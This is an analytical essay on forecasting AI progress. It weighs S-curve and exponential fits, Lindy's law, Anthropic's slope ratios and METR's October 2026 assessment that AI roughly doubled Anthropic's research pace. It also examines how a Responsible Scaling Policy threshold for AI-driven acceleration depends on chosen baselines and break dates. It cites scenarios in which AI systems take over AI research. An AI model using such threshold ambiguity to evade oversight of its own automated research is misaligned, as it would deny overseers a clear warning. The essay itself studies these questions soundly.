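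The second model failed at first because its projections, like those of the seven-month exponential, were too low. Ge and colleagues report that they stay close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, when METR's trend reaches a task horizon of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level five months earlier. A higher ceiling on reasoning and a later inflection could make the model fit the data, so its failure doesn't refute the idea that the effects of separate technologies multiply.

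The later results refute the June 2025 date and the ceiling of about three and a half hours. The horizon gained more minutes per month after that date than before it, whereas an S-curve's growth slows after its inflection point. The results don't rule out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, or an eventual slowdown in growth. For example, a curve with a doubling time of four months that passed 12 hours in February 2026 and had a ceiling of 1,000 hours would inflect in about spring 2028. Up to now, it would be nearly indistinguishable from an exponential.

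METR's original chart would also have been poorly suited to detecting the slowdown predicted for June 2026, because its horizon measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. If newer models solved nearly every task, their measured horizons could bunch together even while the models kept improving, and an S-curve fitted to those horizons would describe the limits of the test.

### The dispute over a default forecast

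The blogger Scott Alexander uses the paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He calls it the Wharton paper, after the university's business school, and puts it first in a list of mistaken S-curves, followed by official forecasts that kept expecting growth in solar power to level off and United Nations projections that kept expecting the decline in birth rates to level off. Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects to people expecting it to happen at the moment they do their analysis.

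That is a fair criticism of the June 2025 date. It is less fair to treat the curve as a prediction, because Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. Their wording invited the misreading, though. The preprint's conclusion says that the increase "is not exponential", and the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Both statements deny exponential growth, which doesn't follow from showing that the evidence for it is fragile.

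Alexander also proposes a default for trends whose causes nobody understands. Known as Lindy's law, it says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is *A* years old, the chance that it continues for at least another *s* years is

A / (A + s).

If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the median forecast is that it will last seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure. Seven years is only the median under this formula, though he calls it the average. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long runs.

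The forecast from Lindy's law depends heavily on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If AI progress sped up in 2024, its present trend was only about two years old in 2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises from 22% to 50%. That change could be a further acceleration. Lindy's law is therefore a weak guide to when growth will slow, even if one accepts it.

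Alexander recommends it only to people who treat AI as a black box, and prefers forecasts based on what drives the trend. Developers' budgets and the supply of chips and electricity are at least partly known, and they could limit growth regardless of how long the trend has lasted. People who predict a plateau can likewise be asked which of these limits will take effect, and when.

One reply to Alexander rejects the argument over curve shapes altogether. In its sequel, *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey wants forecasters to state in advance what would prove them wrong. He faults METR for committing to an exponential and a doubling time without saying which results would make it give up the exponential. As an alternative, he describes the physicist Didier Sornette's model of financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date with increasingly frequent oscillations.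 If the date passes without a change of regime, the model has failed. Runchey doesn't fit it to METR's horizons because the series is too short to estimate the model's seven parameters.

By this standard, the S-curve had a real advantage. One AI model with a horizon clearly above the ceiling was enough to refute it, whereas forecasters can fit faster growth with an exponential by shortening its doubling time from seven months to four. The test would have been much clearer if Ge and colleagues had printed the ceiling's value, though they did ask for later data to be used to judge which growth models had forecast better.

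The case for a plateau now depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time to prevent it. Scott Alexander's follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the main discoveries behind today's language models. The last four are modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer architecture in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If advances keep arriving at such intervals, each could begin to raise overall capability before the previous one levels off. But the list was selected in hindsight and doesn't show how much each discovery added. In a multiplicative model, a new component with a low ceiling would delay the plateau only briefly.

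## Anthropic's rate of progress before and after October 2025

Most disputes over bends in AI trends rely on public scores, because companies keep private the records that could explain the bends. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study some of its private records. METR concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was probably the main reason.

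### The slope ratio in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, describing its tests. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic tracked progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

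To look for an acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at a chosen earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, this ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the split.

A range that wide is what one would expect when the newest model is far above the old line. Suppose earlier models lie on a line that rises by *s* points a year, and the newest model is *J* points above it. If the later part of the trend covers *W* years and ends at that model, then

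slope ratio ≈ 1 + J / (sW).

Anthropic later gave figures for *J* and *s* in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope (*s*) of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points (*J*) above that line, or five months ahead of it. With these figures, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6 if the later part starts two months before Mythos Preview, 1.9 if it starts six months before, and 1.4 if it starts a year before. One model's lead over the trend can therefore produce almost the whole published range.

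Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored only about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars. The slope ratio uses only record scores, so it excludes Opus 4.7, whose score suggests that the old pace had continued.

Anthropic kept a section on the AECI in its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card, published in September, and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. These figures are lower than most of the spring range, but they cover more models released after Mythos Preview and depend less on Mythos Preview's score.

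### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw training compute figures, internal benchmark scores, measures of algorithmic efficiency, forecasts for a future model and records of how much the company spent running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

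The main estimate is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that isn't public, is that the pace on well-specified tasks is roughly double what it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

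Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Including them removes the delay before release, which helps in judging the current pace, but all the models then have to be dated the same way. If a chart dated released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest models would appear too early and the last stretch would look too steep. At the old pace, a two-month difference in dating amounts to more than two points.

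The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 also doesn't cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more widely than that across the methods METR considered.

Starting the fast period in October 2025 puts Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in it, but the line Anthropic used to judge Opus 4.7 treated models up to Opus 4.6 as part of the old trend. In the online forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an old pace of about 15 if the ratio is 1.9. If growth had changed from 15 to 29 points a year in October, a model released the following April should be about 7 points above the old line. Mythos Preview roughly fits this, but Opus 4.7 doesn't. The test is weak because Anthropic's line included the models from that winter. If they were already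 above the old trend, they pulled the line up and made Opus 4.7 look closer to the old trend than it was.

METR lists several reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report disagreement within METR's team, though most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

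### Evidence from outside the curve

METR's investigation is most valuable for the evidence it adds beyond the scores. METR first examined whether compute explained the faster progress, and is confident that it doesn't, because training compute hadn't started growing faster. This removes the most obvious alternative to better research methods, which outsiders could not have ruled out from public data.

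Differences in compute could still be part of the explanation, because training compute can grow at a steady rate on average while individual models fall above or below the trend. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the same compute trend as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out later, were well below it. That would help explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 even though compute growth hadn't sped up. Confirming this would require compute figures for each model.

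METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a great deal of uncertainty. Staff said that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions still matter less, though METR saw signs that this will soon change.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 speedup, so the bend in October 2025 shouldn't be read as the date when AI began to speed up Anthropic's research. On METR's account, progress first sped up for several reasons and AI's share of the effect grew over the following year, so a single break date can't describe both stages.

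The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge also changed at about this time. *When AI builds itself* describes two "inflection points" in this amount, which would be kinks in the terms used here. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The new abilities are a possible cause that can be dated without the AECI, but only to within a year, so they can't confirm that the change came in October.

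Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect than the benchmark scores do. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated their output at an average of about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

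A rough calculation shows how far apart the two kinds of evidence are. In Ord's feedback model, progress rises with research labour to the power λ. If AI multiplied labour by 12 but progress by only 1.7, λ would be about 0.2. If λ were 0.5, the same increase in labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. So either staff greatly overestimate their gains, or something else, such as the compute available for experiments, strongly limits how much extra labour can speed up progress.

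Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain, made in the Mythos Preview card, raised similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the claim was unclear. Read literally, it would mean that Anthropic valued the AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

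The interviews don't all support AI as the main cause either. METR's public report quotes eleven researchers, and by dprkay's count two mentioned hiring. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the words "non-AI factor".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

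Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check, but he defended them, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

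There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models. Its staff had also thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, and the evidence changed their minds. But Anthropic supplied that evidence while preparing to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside has been able to repeat the analysis. The finding about compute is therefore strong testimony, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

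### A jump or a continuing acceleration

The AECI scores are consistent with two interpretations. Mythos Preview may have been a one-time jump, after which progress returned to roughly its old pace, or Anthropic may now be improving its models at a faster pace that will last. The difference matters more for forecasting 2027 than for describing the past, because a one-time jump would not add new gains each year.

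In the spring, analysts' only evidence was Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's index score into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon in the two months since Opus 4.6, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the same index to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours. METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with both estimates, so the size of the jump remained uncertain.

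Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was always sceptical of the jump interpretation. He considers it valid if one looks only at public models, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay agrees that METR's data exclude a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by faster growth fits them quite well. To show this, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier slope in one version, and 1.69 times in another that allows ten weeks for the new model to affect research.

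A combination of this kind would not be unusual. Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster trend when reasoning models arrived.

The table shows what three versions of events imply. The calculations use Anthropic's figures of 13.6 points a year for the old pace and 5.8 points for the jump, and are based on new models arriving at even intervals. The old trend is held fixed, and the fitted ratios come from a line that starts on it in October 2025.

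| What happened | Fitted ratio in October 2026 | Fitted ratio in October 2027 | Points gained between those dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in April 2026, then the old pace | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14 |
| The same jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 1.7 | 1.7 | 22 |
| No jump, but 1.9 times the old pace from October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 26 |

A one-time jump with no lasting change of pace gives a ratio of about 1.5 after a year, at the bottom of METR's interval. To produce 1.9, the jump would have to be about 11 points, nearly twice the size that Anthropic reported. This explanation is therefore unlikely but can't be ruled out, especially since a few unreleased models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

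New releases will show fairly quickly whether the faster pace is lasting. Growth at 1.9 times the old pace adds about 3 more points than the old pace would in three months, and 12 more in a year. If Anthropic's next few record-setting models all fall back towards a line parallel to the old one, the acceleration was mostly a jump. Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score in November doesn't settle the question, because it is a single model's score on a different index.

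New data will help much less in distinguishing the other two readings, whose predictions differ by only 4 points after another year. The difference between them is clearer in the winter before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 should have been about 4 points above the old trend in February if growth sped up in October 2025, but close to the trend if Mythos Preview started the change. Scores for unreleased models from that winter could therefore help more than another year of releases.

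Comparisons within one family of models could also help, since they avoid mixing large models with smaller ones. By dprkay's estimate, the Mythos models have improved by 27 to 29 points a year, about twice the old pace. That is evidence against a one-time jump with no change in pace, but the estimate assumes that the unreleased Model 4 is a Mythos model, which dprkay guessed from its timing and high score. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend is steeper, at 34.8 points a year. The two trends can't both last, because the weaker models would soon overtake the Mythos models. Anthropic may have used Mythos models to help train the smaller ones, which would let them catch up for a while without a lasting increase in pace.

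The apparent change could also be noise. dprkay says that the error bars are very large, and that an index built from benchmarks may favour straight lines because people design new tests in response to the latest models.

Some forecasters go further and expect the pace to keep rising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster AI progress than the rest of the group, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones. They all now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

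Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he says the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz was also surprised that others found METR's result surprising, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

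A slope ratio of 1.9 isn't enough to support these forecasts, because it fits a constant pace at about twice the old rate just as well as a pace that is still rising. For growth to compound, better models have to speed up research enough to produce still better models sooner, as in the feedback model. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

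There are also reasons to doubt that the recent inputs can keep growing. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, daily AI spending by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable. dprkay also suspects that reinforcement learning already takes too much of the training compute for its share to double again. Anthropic can keep hiring, but experienced researchers are scarce.

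If growth compounds, the fitted break should move later as more data arrive, and the ratio measured from October 2025 should rise through 2027. dprkay already suspects a similar pattern, with a pace about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and about twice only recently. On that view, METR's judgement about October 2026 is right, but its single line since October 2025 doesn't show a further change in pace.

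Naam's objection that benchmarks overstate progress in real research applies to all these readings. The pace of progress could double on well-specified tasks but change much less in Anthropic's less tidy work. Naam relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published equally detailed figures. Anthropic could test the objection by publishing monthly figures on how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths.

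### A safety threshold stated as a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when more capable models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" due to AI. The version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from compute or other inputs.

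Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Based only on the public version, she judges that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company was slightly more cautious in the filing for its share sale, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

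A rule like this depends heavily on where the old period ends and the new one begins. Suppose again that a jump of 5.8 points in April 2026 is the only change of pace, with the old trend held fixed, and that an analyst measures the slope ratio in October 2026.

| Break placed in | Length of later period (months) | Fitted slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 18 | 1.2 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 1.5 |
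| January 2026 | 9 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 6 | 2.3 |

The analyst can turn a modest speed-up into one that exceeds the threshold by moving the break one year, even though models were improving at the same pace before and after the jump. In the policy, "sustained" describes the old rate. Requiring the new rate to be sustained too would guard against this mistake, but it would also delay the warning. If the pace were 1.5 times the old rate for nine months and then 2.5 times for three, the average over the year would still be only 1.75 times the old rate.

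The ratio depends just as much on the baseline. With a recent slope of 29 points a year and a ratio of 1.9, the old slope is about 15.3. If it were 14.5, less than one point a year lower, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic's figure of 13.6 from the spring would give 2.1, if the index hasn't been rescaled since. The ratio could also be lower, because the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate, not the average. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 20% above its average, 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Nobody can tell whether it did without knowing how many months count as "sustained".

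Even with the dates fixed, the data can't show whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. If METR's interval is treated as a probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. That is enough for a company that acts on a substantial chance, but not for one that must be nearly certain. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" supports acting earlier, because it also covers a doubling that the company only foresees.

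Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga (2026) puts it, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It also lowered its confidence in this conclusion, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic's policy instead compares the present pace with a past one. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes research about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI hasn't doubled its pace and still meet both conditions of its policy.

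The private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

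With an interval as wide as METR's, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. A company could avoid arguments over such small margins by deciding in advance on the baseline, the minimum length of the later period, how to treat jumps, and what probability of a doubling would require it to act. It could also use several thresholds, with modest precautions at 1.5 times the old pace and stricter ones at twice the old pace, so that less would depend on a single fitted date.
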